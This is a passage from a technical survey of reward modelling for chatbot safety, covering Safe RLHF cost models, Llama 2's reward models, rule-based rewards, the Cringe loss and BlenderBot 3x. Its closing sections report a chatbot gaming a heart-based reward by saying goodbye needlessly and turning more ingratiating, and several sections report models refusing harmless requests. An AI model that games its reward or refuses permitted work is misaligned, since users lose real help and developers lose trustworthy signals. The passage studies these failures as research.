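Guessing would give about 50%, so these models had learned something systematically wrong for the other task. Suppose that in 80 of 100 harmlessness comparisons, one reply complies with a dangerous request and the other refuses. A model trained only on helpfulness might prefer the compliant reply in 60 of those 80. It would get 20 of the 80 right, plus about 10 of the other 20 by chance, for an accuracy of about 30%.

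Models trained on a mixture could do well on both tests. The small ones had a distinct best mixture near the middle, while the large ones stayed close to their best accuracy over most of the range. Bai and colleagues found the same pattern when they kept the data fixed and changed the weight $\lambda$ on the harmlessness loss:

$$L = L_{\text{helpful}} + \lambda L_{\text{harmless}}$$

Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 lowered helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% in the smallest model but by only 1.5% in the largest.

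They suggest that a model may first identify the type of request and then apply the matching standard, and that larger models are better at identifying the type. Another of their experiments is consistent with this guess. They measured how far the internal activations for a prompt lay from those for ordinary helpfulness prompts, and used the distance to detect attempts to provoke harm. With ten harmful examples to learn from, the AUC was 0.94 for the largest model and 0.86 for the smallest. However, the two sets of prompts came from different tasks, so the distances may reflect differences in style as well as in harmfulness.

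If both replies help someone plan a bank robbery, a label marking the worse one can't teach even a large model what a good reply looks like. Bai and colleagues recommend having workers pick the best reply instead, though they had noticed in early trials that people trying to provoke harm found it confusing to choose the least harmful reply and sometimes made mistakes.

### A cost model with a boundary at zero

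*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated helpfulness from safety at the labelling stage. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training a language model to write replies that a reward model scores highly.) Crowdworkers first checked each reply against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then compared pairs of replies twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness.

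The reward model learns from the helpfulness comparisons with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. A second model, the cost model, learns from the harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels together:

$$L_C = -\log\sigma(C_w - C_l) - \log\sigma(s_w C_w) - \log\sigma(s_l C_l)$$

Here $C_w$ is the cost of the more harmful reply and $C_l$ the cost of the less harmful one. The sign $s$ is +1 if crowdworkers marked the reply unsafe and −1 if they marked it safe. The first term depends only on the gap between the costs, as in any Bradley-Terry model. The other two terms push the costs of unsafe replies above zero and those of safe replies below it, so that zero becomes the boundary between safe and unsafe.

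Suppose the detailed answer has a cost of 2.0 and the refusal has a cost of −1.5. The three terms are 0.03, 0.13 and 0.20, which add up to 0.36. Adding 3 to both costs leaves the first term unchanged, but the refusal's cost becomes 1.5, which has the wrong sign, and the total rises to 1.74.

The cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds of their project correctly classified 85.8% of test replies as safe or unsafe by the sign of its score, but it ranked only 70.4% of pairs correctly. Ranking is harder partly because both replies in a pair can be safe, or both unsafe. Classification accuracy was 95.6% in the first round and fell to about 85% in the next two, after the researchers began attacking their chat model to find prompts it handled badly, which presumably made the test harder.

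Separate questions also produced more consistent labels. Crowdworkers agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they weighed both in one overall preference. If chance agreement is 50%, these figures correspond to kappas of 0.38, 0.33 and 0.23. Researchers checked a tenth of the labels and approved at least 90% of those for helpfulness or safety, but fewer than 80% of the overall preferences.

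*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects to the first term of the cost loss because crowdworkers have to rank one reply as more harmful even when both are harmless, and training then assigns that reply a higher cost. The paper gives two examples in which a Safe RLHF cost model classifies harmless replies as unsafe, while a fine-tuned classifier labels them correctly.

The loss does not require this mistake, since both costs can be below zero with one lower than the other. But its terms can push a cost in opposite directions. If two harmless replies both have a cost of −1, the first term pushes the lower-ranked reply's cost up with a slope of 0.50, while the classification term pushes it down with a slope of 0.27. The upward push weakens as the other reply's cost falls. A harmless reply's cost could still end up so close to zero that a small error would put it on the wrong side. Two examples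 don't show how often this happens.

### Separate labels on a larger scale

PKU-SafeRLHF (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025), one of the datasets on which Pan and colleagues tested CleanRM, extends this kind of labelling. It contains 265,000 question-and-answer pairs with safety labels covering 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. About half the answers are unsafe, far more than in ordinary conversation. Language models wrote most of the prompts, and 28 annotators labelled the data with help from an AI system.

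The dataset also has 166,800 comparisons, some with separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness and some with a single overall preference. Ji and colleagues used each kind to train three chat models and measured how often each trained model beat its original. With separate labels, win rates were 3.1 to 5.9 percentage points higher for helpfulness and 0.4 to 5.7 points higher for harmlessness. However, the models with separate labels were also trained with Safe RLHF, while the others were trained with ordinary RLHF, so the labels may explain only part of the difference.

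The zero point of their cost model also matched people's judgements fairly well. When annotators graded replies for safety, the safe grades corresponded to costs on one side of zero and the unsafe grades to costs on the other.

### Llama 2's two reward models

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its family of language models, describes separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Both learned from pairwise comparisons. The table shows how often each one preferred the same reply as the annotators:

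| Test set | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, helpfulness | 63.2% | 56.2% |
| Meta, safety | 62.8% | 64.5% |
| Anthropic, helpfulness | 72.0% | 55.4% |
| Anthropic, harmlessness | 71.0% | 74.7% |

Each model did best on its own subject. Unlike Bai and colleagues' models, neither fell below 50% on the other subject, probably because Meta didn't keep the data fully separate. The helpfulness model's training data included safety comparisons, and about 10% of the safety model's data concerned helpfulness. That 10% was especially useful when both replies were safe, since the choice then depended on something other than safety.

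On Meta's safety test, the safety model was only 1.7 points more accurate overall than the helpfulness model. The case for a second model is stronger on the pairs where annotators had called one reply "significantly better". On those pairs, the safety model scored 94.3% and the helpfulness model 89.9%, so the helpfulness model made nearly twice as many errors. On the clearest helpfulness pairs, the safety model was 16 points behind the helpfulness model.

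Most of the safety comparisons contained no information about the boundary between safe and unsafe replies, because both replies were safe in 47% of them and both were unsafe in 35%. In the remaining 18%, annotators preferred a safe reply to an unsafe one. Meta left out comparisons in which they preferred the unsafe reply, because it believed that people would also find safer replies better. Dai and colleagues avoided this assumption by asking two questions.

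### A weighted sum or a threshold

The simplest way to combine a reward $R$ and a cost $C$ is a weighted sum, $R - \nu C$, where a larger $\nu$ puts more weight on safety. A threshold rule instead discards every reply with a cost above zero and picks the remaining reply with the highest reward.

Suppose one user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi network and another wants to recover the password of their own router. The bot can give instructions or refuse:

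| Request and reply | $R$ | $C$ | $R - C$ | $R - 2C$ | Passes threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour's network, instructions | 4.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | No |
| Neighbour's network, refusal | 0.5 | −1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Own router, instructions | 4.0 | −0.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 | Yes |
| Own router, refusal | 0.5 | −3.0 | 3.5 | 6.5 | Yes |

No weight makes the weighted sum rank the replies correctly for both requests. It ranks the instructions first both times if the weight is below 1.4, and the refusal first both times if the weight is above 1.4. This happens because the weighted sum depends only on the gaps between the two replies, which are 3.5 in reward and 2.5 in cost for both requests. The threshold rule also depends on whether a reply's cost is above or below zero, so it picks the refusal for the neighbour's network and the instructions for the user's own router.

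The two rules often give the same result. If the instructions for the neighbour's network were vague and had a reward of only 1.0, both the threshold rule and a weighted sum with a weight of 1 would select the refusal. The results differ when a harmful reply is useful enough to outweigh its harm, or when a refusal is so much safer than a harmless answer that the gain in safety outweighs the answer's usefulness.

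With a threshold, small errors near zero matter a great deal. If the cost model gave the router instructions a cost of 0.1 instead of −0.5, the rule would discard them, however useful they were. The weighted sum with a weight of 1 would still rank them first, by 3.9 to 3.5. Dai and colleagues' cost model put about 14% of test replies on the wrong side of zero, so such errors would not be rare. The developer also needs a fallback, such as a standard refusal, for when every candidate has a cost above zero.

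Llama 2 uses its safety score if the prompt is tagged as potentially dangerous or if the safety score is below 0.15, and its helpfulness score otherwise. On Meta's safety test, the 0.15 cutoff caught only 55% of the unsafe replies, though 89% of the replies it caught were unsafe. The other 45% of unsafe replies would be judged on safety only if their prompts were tagged. If a tag wrongly marked the router question as dangerous, the helpfulness score would not affect the choice.

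A developer can also adjust the weight during training. Dai and colleagues raised it when the average cost of the chat model's replies was above a limit and lowered it when the average was below. They compared this with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100, using GPT-4 as the judge. The very low and very high weights improved either helpfulness or safety at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the adjusted weight.

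Their limit applies to the average cost, however, not to each reply. Nine refusals with a cost of −2 each and one dangerous answer with a cost of 10 have an average cost of −0.8, which is below zero. A developer can set a stricter limit to make this less likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) also treats costs above zero as harmful, but uses a probabilistic constraint. A developer who uses more than two scores, as Meta did when it trained a chat model on three rewards, has more weights or limits to choose.

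### Comparing ways to combine the labels

*Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (Liang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tests five methods on PKU-SafeRLHF. Two of them, BFPO and a simpler method called safety-first here, merge the helpfulness and harmlessness labels into one ranking before training. In safety-first, the more helpful reply ranks higher if both are safe, and otherwise the less harmful one does.

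The other three methods keep the labels separate for longer. Safe RLHF uses a reward model and a cost model. Reward Soup trains one chat model for each quality and averages their parameters. Liang and colleagues' method, Preference Vector, trains one model to be helpful and another to be unhelpful, then subtracts the second's parameters from the first's. It does the same for harmlessness and adds both differences to the original model. A developer can then change the balance by scaling either difference, without further training.

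GPT-4o scored the replies for helpfulness and harmlessness, with higher scores being better:

| Method | Labels | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-first | Merged | 5.3 / 6.4 | 5.6 / 6.5 | 4.9 / 6.3 |
| BFPO | Merged | 5.2 / 5.7 | 5.4 / 5.9 | 4.7 / 5.9 |
| Safe RLHF | Separate | 5.4 / 7.5 | 5.9 / 8.4 | 3.4 / 8.5 |
| Reward Soup | Separate | 5.6 / 8.6 | 5.8 / 8.6 | 4.9 / 8.7 |
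| Preference Vector | Separate | 5.6 / 7.9 | 6.1 / 8.0 | 5.0 / 7.4 |

Every method with separate labels made all three language models more harmless than either method with merged labels did. Helpfulness was usually as good or better, except that Safe RLHF made Mistral much less helpful.

Part of the difference could come from the training algorithm, because Safe RLHF and Reward Soup use reinforcement learning and the merged methods don't. Safety-first and Preference Vector are the fairest pair to compare, because both train directly on preference data without a reward model. Preference Vector still scored higher on both qualities, but it also trains on reversed labels, so separating helpfulness from safety isn't the only difference between them. An automatic toxicity scorer showed no advantage for separate labels, perhaps because it mainly detects rude language, and dangerous instructions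 can be polite.

### Written rules in place of safety labels

A developer who knows what a good refusal looks like can describe it in written rules instead of collecting thousands of labels. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. They divided requests into those the model should answer, those it should briefly refuse, and those it should refuse sympathetically, such as requests for methods of self-harm. The rules for each type rank replies using short yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reply contains an apology, criticises the user or complies with the request.

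A language model estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement is true. The total score is a weighted sum of these probabilities plus the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

Refusing raises a reply's score for one type of request and lowers it for another, which avoids the problem in the wifi example. But the system has to sort the requests correctly. When it marked a training request as one to answer, human labellers agreed only 85% of the time.

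To set the weights, the researchers had a language model write four replies of known quality to each of about 6,700 prompts, for example one ideal refusal, two clumsy ones and one harmful answer. They then chose weights that gave better replies higher total scores, using the loss

$$L = \max(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{worse}} - R_{\text{better}})$$

which is zero once the better reply leads by at least 1. Take the instructions for the neighbour's network, with a helpfulness score of 4.0, and the refusal, with 0.5. If the only rule subtracts $w$ for harmful content, the loss is $\max(0, 4.5 - w)$, so training raises $w$ to at least 4.5. For an even more useful harmful answer, with a score of 8.0, $w$ would have to be 8.5. The rules therefore don't set an absolute limit, and a weight that was large enough for the fitting data could be too small later.

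### How the rules compared with human labels

Mu and colleagues trained one chat model with these rules, one with human safety labels, and one on helpfulness alone. Members of the team who knew the policy well then judged the replies without knowing which model had written them. The percentages they published fit about 330 replies per model, including 268 to harmless requests:

| Training | Unsafe replies | Needless refusals | Combined F1 |
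|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 21 (6.4%) | 5 (1.9%) | 95.8 |
| Human safety labels | 0 (0%) | 41 (15.3%) | 91.7 |
| Rules | 9 (2.7%) | 8 (3.0%) | 97.1 |

The model with rules had the highest F1, which here combines the share of replies that weren't unsafe with the share of harmless requests that the model didn't refuse. But the model with no safety training also had a higher F1 than the one trained on human labels. The percentages of unsafe replies are also low because most of the requests were harmless, and only about 70 called for a refusal. If all nine unsafe replies from the model with rules were to those 70, it failed on roughly one in eight of them, while the model trained on human labels failed on none.

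A larger test used 790 WildChat requests that a moderation model had flagged as unsafe. Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier, judged unsafe 4.8% of the replies from the model with rules, 1.2% from the one with human labels and 14.3% from the one trained only for helpfulness. A developer who considers unsafe replies much worse than needless refusals might reasonably choose the human labels.

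The needless refusals may have come more from which replies the annotators compared than from their judgement. The first model trained on their labels refused every harmless request in the test. Only a third of the comparisons for harmless requests included a refusal as a bad example, so the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. This imbalance was enough to cause the problem even though safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training set. The researchers added a bad refusal to every harmless request and retrained the model to produce the one in the table. Further corrections might have reduced its refusals more.

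Using rules required far fewer human labels. The researchers labelled 518 replies to refine the instructions for the language model that checks the statements. When they cut the human safety data for the other method to 518 replies, the resulting model did slightly worse on both safety and needless refusals than the model with rules and the one with all the human labels. Different people had labelled the two sets, so this is only a rough comparison.

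### Who chooses the rules and the weights

Someone still has to decide what the rules are, but Mu and colleagues argue that human annotators need written instructions too, and that mistakes in those are slower to fix. In one of their experiments, annotators favoured replies about self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help someone in another country. A developer can correct a written rule without collecting new labels, as with gpt-oss-safeguard's policies, but has to notice the mistake first. An annotator may object to a bad instruction that a language model would simply apply.

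The language model that grades replies against the rules can also make mistakes. On the hand-labelled replies, the largest grader judged 93.6% of the statements correctly and the smallest only 43.8%. Chat models trained with smaller graders refused more harmless requests. Mu and colleagues warn that language models may carry their biases into the scores, and suggest combining rules with human data.

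The weights also matter. The researchers tried setting them by hand, with evenly spaced values from +1 for an ideal reply to −1 for one with harmful content, and then tried multiplying these values by ten. These models generally refused more harmless requests than the model with fitted weights. However, the model with the larger values was about as safe as the one trained on human labels, and it refused far fewer harmless requests than that model did. Fitting takes only a few minutes on a laptop, so there is little reason to set the weights by hand. The fitted weights still depend on the rankings in the synthetic data, which come from the developer's policy.

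Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, tried to automate the choice of rules. They had GPT-4 write 400 safety rules and kept the 100 that overlapped least. For each pair of replies, their method picks the five rules on which the replies differ most, with some preference for rules relevant to the prompt:

$$\max_{s}\; \sum_i s_i\,\big|\psi_i(A) - \psi_i(B)\big| + \gamma\,\text{sim}(x, u_i)$$

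Here $s_i$ is 1 for the chosen rules and 0 for the rest, $\psi_i$ is a reply's score under rule $u_i$, and the last term measures how similar the rule is to the prompt $x$. If one reply reveals a stranger's address and the other doesn't, they might score 0.2 and 0.9 under a privacy rule. Both would score 1.0 under a rule about animal cruelty, so that rule wouldn't help choose between them. The reply with the higher average score over the five chosen rules is preferred.

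Scoring every reply under all 100 rules would be slow, so a small language model learns to predict which five to use. The researchers used the method to label 1,000 pairs and continued training an existing reward model on them. Its score on the safety part of RewardBench, a public test of reward models, rose from 92.7% to 95.1%, the highest on the leaderboard in January 2025.

Most of the improvement came from preferring refusals more often:

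| | Should refuse (490 prompts) | Should answer (250 prompts) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 90.8% | 96.4% | 92.7% |
| After training with the rules | 96.1% | 93.2% | 95.1% |

The model got 26 more prompts right among those it should refuse, and eight fewer among those it should answer. The overall score rose by 2.4 points, but the test has nearly twice as many prompts that the model should refuse. If both kinds counted equally, the score would have risen by only about one point.

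The same thing happened when Li and colleagues relabelled 5,000 comparisons from Bai and colleagues' dataset. Replacing the original human labels with the new ones raised the overall score from 91.2% to 93.7%, but accuracy on prompts that the model should answer fell from 94.0% to 89.6%. Accuracy probably fell because all 100 rules concern safety, and refusing even a harmless request breaks few of them. OpenAI's rules rank a refusal of a harmless request as unacceptable, and a similar rule in Li and colleagues' pool might have prevented some of the loss.

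## What happens when a dialogue model is trained on these scores

Developers can use a reward model to choose between candidate replies, or they can train the chatbot to write replies that score well. Xu and colleagues trained BlenderBot 3x this way, and crowdworkers approved of 94.4% of its replies, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. But in their smaller tests, this training did not make replies safer, even though the reward model had learned from several safety datasets. When Meta later trained a chatbot to earn heart reactions, users gave it more hearts, but it also became less helpful and said goodbye too often.

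### The Cringe loss

Training on good replies is simple because the ordinary language-model loss raises the probability of each token in the reply. Bad replies are harder to learn from because the label "bad" doesn't include a better reply. *The Cringe Loss* (Adolphs, Gao and colleagues, 2022) takes the alternatives from the model's own predictions.

Suppose a user mentions failing an exam, the bot replies "You are an idiot", and the reply gets a "bad" label. At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. After "You are an", "idiot" might score 3.0, "inspiration" 2.5, "amazing" 2.0 and "honest" 1.0. The method takes the highest-scoring tokens other than the one in the bad reply, here the last three, and draws one at random in proportion to the model's own probabilities. "Inspiration" has a 55% chance. With $s^-$ for the score of the bad token and $s^+$ for the score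 of the alternative, the loss is

$$L_{\text{Cringe}} = \log\left(1 + e^{\,s^- - s^+}\right) = -\log\sigma(s^+ - s^-)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss applied to two tokens instead of two replies. If the draw is "inspiration", the loss is 0.97, and training pushes "idiot" down and "inspiration" up with an equal slope of 0.62. Once "idiot" has fallen to 1.5 and "inspiration" has risen to 3.0, the loss is 0.20 and the slope is much smaller.

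The same calculation applies to every token of every bad reply. The total loss adds the result to the ordinary loss on good replies, with a weight $\alpha$ that the developer chooses:

$$L = L_{\text{good}} + \alpha L_{\text{Cringe}}$$

The words "You are an" also count as bad here, although they are harmless. Good replies that contain the same words presumably offset most of this effect. The method also needs a model that is already fairly good, because if "moron" were among the top alternatives, the loss would sometimes make it more likely.

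An older method, unlikelihood training, lowers the probability of the bad token without picking an alternative. The slope of its loss equals the bad token's probability, so it has little effect on tokens that are fairly unlikely. If "idiot" and "inspiration" each had a probability of 10%, the slope would be 0.10 for unlikelihood training and 0.50 for the Cringe loss.

After the first round of training, the model writes new replies to the training prompts, a classifier labels them good or bad, and the model trains again on the enlarged dataset. This gives the model feedback on its current mistakes, which may differ from those it made before training.

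Adolphs and colleagues tested the method by giving a 400-million-parameter chatbot toxic comments from Wikipedia. The original bot's replies were safe 59.4% of the time. Using a classifier to choose among the bot's candidate replies raised this to 74.6%, unlikelihood training to 86.7%, and one round of Cringe training to 94.5%. Further training on the bot's own labelled replies raised it to 99.9%, with no loss of performance in a test of ordinary conversation. Using the same classifier to label replies for training and to score the final replies probably inflated the last figure, but a separate toxicity scorer also showed a large improvement.

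These labels came from people who had no reason to mislead the bot. Adolphs and colleagues warn that a public chatbot would also attract trolls, whose labels might need cleaning before they are used.

### Users' labels or a reward model's labels

Xu and colleagues had both kinds of label for the BlenderBot 3 conversations, so they could compare training directly on the users' reactions with training on a reward model's predictions. They ran these tests on a 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot 3.

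They measured the share of replies that their default reward model classified as good, and an F1 score for word overlap with replies that members of the research lab had written to the same messages. The default reward model was trained on annotated labels, organic feedback and safety datasets, and had a reward accuracy of 87.5%.

| Added to the training data | Called good by the reward model | Word overlap (F1) |
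|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 83.3% | 16.52 |
| Public dialogue datasets | 82.9% | 16.29 |
| Also all the bot's messages, unlabelled | 84.2% | 16.63 |
| Also users' thumbs up and down | 85.1% | 15.22 |
| Also labels from a reward model trained on organic feedback | 89.5% | 16.78 |
| Also good replies only, chosen by the default reward model | 90.3% | 16.64 |
| Also good and bad labels from the default reward model | 90.4% | 17.48 |
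| The same, with two rounds of training | 94.5% | 17.76 |

Training the chatbot directly on users' reactions helped little. The first score rose slightly, but word overlap fell below the original model's. Crowdworkers had labeled about half of the disliked replies good, so the Cringe loss was probably training the bot to avoid many acceptable replies.

The same reactions were much more useful as training data for a reward model. One reason is that the reward model could label all 2.8 million of the bot's messages, about 29 times as many as users had reacted to. Another is that a classifier can average out careless reactions. Xu and colleagues didn't test the reward model's labels on only the messages that users had reacted to, so it is unclear which reason matters more.

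The two measures give different estimates of how much the dialogue model gained from better labels. The default reward model was about seven points more accurate than the one trained on organic feedback. The organic-trained model produced 88% of the default model's improvement over training on the public datasets alone in the first score, but only 41% in word overlap. Each version was trained only once, and word overlap is a crude measure because a good reply can share few words with the researcher's.

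The first score has a bigger problem. The default reward model graded the tests, and in the last three rows it had also chosen the training labels. A chatbot trained on its labels learns its mistakes as well as its good judgements, and those mistakes then count as successes in the test. The improvement from 90.4% to 94.5% in the second round is especially hard to interpret for this reason, though word overlap also rose slightly. (The paper's text gives 90.4% for two rounds, but this is the table's figure for one.)

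Negative examples barely changed the reward model's score, which was 90.3% without them and 90.4% with them, but word overlap was 0.84 points higher with them. If that difference is real, a developer who kept only the good replies would lose useful feedback, and the reward model's score wouldn't show it.

### Human judgements of BlenderBot 3x

For the full model, with 175 billion parameters, Xu and colleagues used people as judges. They took 213 real conversations that they had not used to train the reward model, had each version of the bot write replies, and asked crowdworkers to rate them:

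| Crowdworkers' judgement | BlenderBot 3 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 (BlenderBot 3x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 85.3% | 88.7% | 90.9% | 94.4% |
| Nonsensical | 4.6% | 6.0% | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| Ignored the last message | 3.6% | 1.9% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Off topic | 3.2% | 1.3% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Inappropriate | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

The total gain of 9.1 points is too large to be due to chance. The gains from single rounds are less certain because the percentages suggest that each version may have had only about 400 replies.

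After the first round, the researchers noticed that the reward model missed some bad replies, including ones with repeated phrases or without proper punctuation. For later rounds, they added simple rules to catch these and used a label only if the predicted probability was above 80%. They had also removed good examples from users who wrote unsafe messages, following Ju and colleagues. The improvement therefore came from both the reward model and the people who looked for its mistakes.

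The crowdworkers' test is still somewhat biased towards BlenderBot 3x, because the reward model was trained on the same kind of judgement. Users' reactions are a more independent check. When Meta put both versions on the public website, users liked 3.47% of BlenderBot 3x's messages and 2.12% of BlenderBot 3's, and disliked 1.40% and 1.63% respectively. The rise in likes is probably real, but with only 957 conversations in total, the small fall in dislikes could easily be chance.

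Crowdworkers found fewer nonsensical replies from BlenderBot 3x, while users flagged slightly more (0.52%, up from 0.38%). On the website, "nonsensical" also covered incorrect answers, which users may be better able to notice. But if the conversations were as long as the earlier ones, these rates represent only about 30 and 22 flags.

Xu and colleagues had classed all 213 conversations as safe, so the 94.4% figure is weak evidence of how BlenderBot 3x responds when someone is trying to provoke it.

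### Why good replies were not safer replies

Xu and colleagues tested safety with the smaller model. They sorted conversations into four levels, from level 0, in which the website's safety classifier had flagged nothing, to level 3, in which it had flagged at least 5% of the messages. For level 3 they also chose points at which the reward model had called BlenderBot 3's original reply bad. The retrained safety classifier then judged the new replies:

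| Training | Called good by the reward model | Word overlap (F1) | Safe, level 0 | Safe, level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.3% | 16.52 | 98.2% | 64.2% |
| Reward model's labels | 90.4% | 17.48 | 97.8% | 59.8% |
| Also unsafe replies as bad examples | 71.3% | 12.27 | 98.0% | 64.8% |
| Also one stock reply to unsafe messages | 39.7% | 13.82 | 100% | 99.4% |
| Also varied stock replies | 87.7% | 15.59 | 100% | 99.4% |
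| Also paired examples of when to use them | 90.4% | 17.18 | 100% | 99.6% |

Training on the reward model's labels improved both measures of quality but left the bot no safer. In the hardest conversations, the share of safe replies fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. All the safety percentages are multiples of 0.2, which suggests 500 replies per level. With that many replies, a fall of 4.4 points could be chance, but an improvement of any useful size would have been visible.

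This result is surprising because the reward model had a safety accuracy of 98.2% on the standard public test. Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons. The reward model's score covers many things besides safety, and some of the replies it labelled good may have been unsafe, which would have taught the bot to write more unsafe replies. The first reason fits the crowdworkers' annotations, in which only about one bad reply in fifteen was inappropriate, so a chatbot could improve its score a great deal by staying on topic and making sense.

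Adding known unsafe replies as bad examples didn't solve the problem. The bot often became incoherent, and the reward model classified only 71.3% of its replies as good. The Cringe loss had trained the bot to avoid bad replies in sensitive conversations, but the bot had too few examples of good ones to learn from.

The researchers next trained the bot on conversations in which they had replaced its unsafe replies with a stock message that called the subject sensitive and suggested another. When there was only one stock message, the bot learned to use it almost everywhere. Its replies were nearly always safe, but the reward model rated only 39.7% of them as good. Using several templates, each naming something the user had just mentioned, raised this to 87.7%.

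Finally, Xu and colleagues taught the bot when not to use a stock message by adding such messages to safe conversations as bad examples and using the Cringe loss to discourage them. For instance, changing the subject is a good reply when a conversation has turned abusive, but a bad one when a user just wants to know who directed a violent film. With both kinds of example, 99.6% of replies in the hardest conversations were safe. The reward model's score returned to 90.4%, and word overlap was only 0.3 points below that of the model without safety training.

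A stock message is almost certain to count as safe, so a bot that used one in every level 3 conversation would score close to 100%. The result therefore doesn't mean that the bot handled 99.6% of hostile conversations well. Some of those conversations were probably sincere discussions of difficult subjects, in which a user would reasonably want an answer. The published results don't include how often the bot changed the subject. The same safety classifier also chose the unsafe examples for training and judged the final replies.

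Still, the paired examples clearly reduced the overuse of stock messages. Mu and colleagues at OpenAI later used a similar remedy, adding more examples of bad refusals after training on human safety labels made a model refuse harmless requests too often.

### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

BlenderBot 3x learned mainly from a reward model whose training data included crowdworkers' judgements. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used predicted user reactions as a separate reward when training a chatbot. Users of the Meta AI chatbot could press and hold a message to add a heart, and did so for about 0.1% of messages.

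Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they were related to whether people kept using the chatbot. New users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The odds were 5% higher for the same difference in thumbs-up, and 7% lower for a higher share of thumbs-down. These are correlations, so they don't show that getting more hearts from the same users would make them stay.

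Their user-signal model had 8 billion parameters and learned from a million examples, each with up to ten turns. As in Meta's other user-signal models, messages with no reaction had the label 0. Because hearts were rare, the researchers raised their share of the training data to 10%.

On later conversations, the model scored a randomly chosen message with a heart higher than one without 85% of the time. It was even better at comparing whole chatbots. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried them. But none of those versions had been trained to earn hearts, so training hadn't pushed any of them to exploit the model's mistakes.

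Han and colleagues also checked whether a reward model needs pairs of replies to the same message, which user reactions don't provide. They took a public dataset of paired replies, kept one reply from each pair, and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these single replies was only about 3% less accurate at choosing the better of two replies than one trained on the pairs. So the lack of pairs is a fairly small problem, at least when the labels come from annotators.

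A larger problem was that users gave hearts mostly to warm, encouraging messages and to pleasant endings. The model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it scored some justified refusals too low because users rarely give hearts to refusals.

The researchers tried to remove the harmful examples from the training data with a small safety classifier, but this barely reduced the bias. One likely reason is that filtering can't add hearts to good refusals, which are still almost always labeled 0. (Peng and colleagues reversed a similar bias in WildReward by correcting the labels on refusals.) Han and colleagues left the data mostly unfiltered and relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

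### More hearts, less help

The chatbot, a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, trained on three rewards: helpfulness and safety, which came from annotators' comparisons, and predicted hearts. Each reward had its own set of prompts. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote four replies and learned from the one with the highest score, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The researchers kept the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and tried three weights for hearts. They then tested the three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts each:

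| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million replies | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The moderate version received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline (margin of error about 1% to 19%), and the aggressive version received 28% more (19% to 37%). These ranges are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one enthusiastic user can give many hearts. Correcting for this might make the smaller gain indistinguishable from zero, but the larger gain would almost certainly remain.

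A gain of 28% is 280 extra hearts per million replies. The change in the other replies matters more, and it shows in the helpfulness score. Han and colleagues describe the losses in this score as 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because adding a constant to every reply's score would change them. The gap is easier to interpret as a preference. If the difference of 0.25 between the baseline and the aggressive version applied to every prompt, the helpfulness model would predict that annotators prefer the baseline's reply 56% of the time. For the moderate version, the figure would be 52%.

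On prompts designed to provoke safety violations, violations rose by 1.4 and 1.3 percentage points in the two versions. Tripling the weight on hearts didn't make safety worse, so violations don't simply increase with the weight. False refusals fell slightly in both versions. A bias against refusals would produce this, although the changes are small enough that chance could explain some of them.

The most visible side effect was that the chatbot learned to end conversations to get the reward. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive a heart, because people often gave one at the end of a pleasant conversation. In one example, the chatbot answered a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. In another, the aggressive version repeatedly said goodbye to a confused user. Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up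 questions as the baseline.

However, goodbyes explain little of the 28% gain in hearts. If a reply containing "bye" still earned twice as many hearts as an average one, raising the share of such replies from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase the total by only about 2%. The replies had also become more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but their length had hardly changed. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

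It is debatable whether a more cheerful tone is a flaw. Someone who wants company may prefer it, and annotators who judge answers for usefulness could miss that. The repeated goodbyes are a clearer failure, because users had liked them when the conversation was already over.

As future work, Han and colleagues suggest counting predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, instead of adding the two together. This resembles the cost thresholds in the previous section. A goodbye would still earn its reward when the user was leaving, but not when the user had just said hello.

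### The GPT-4o update

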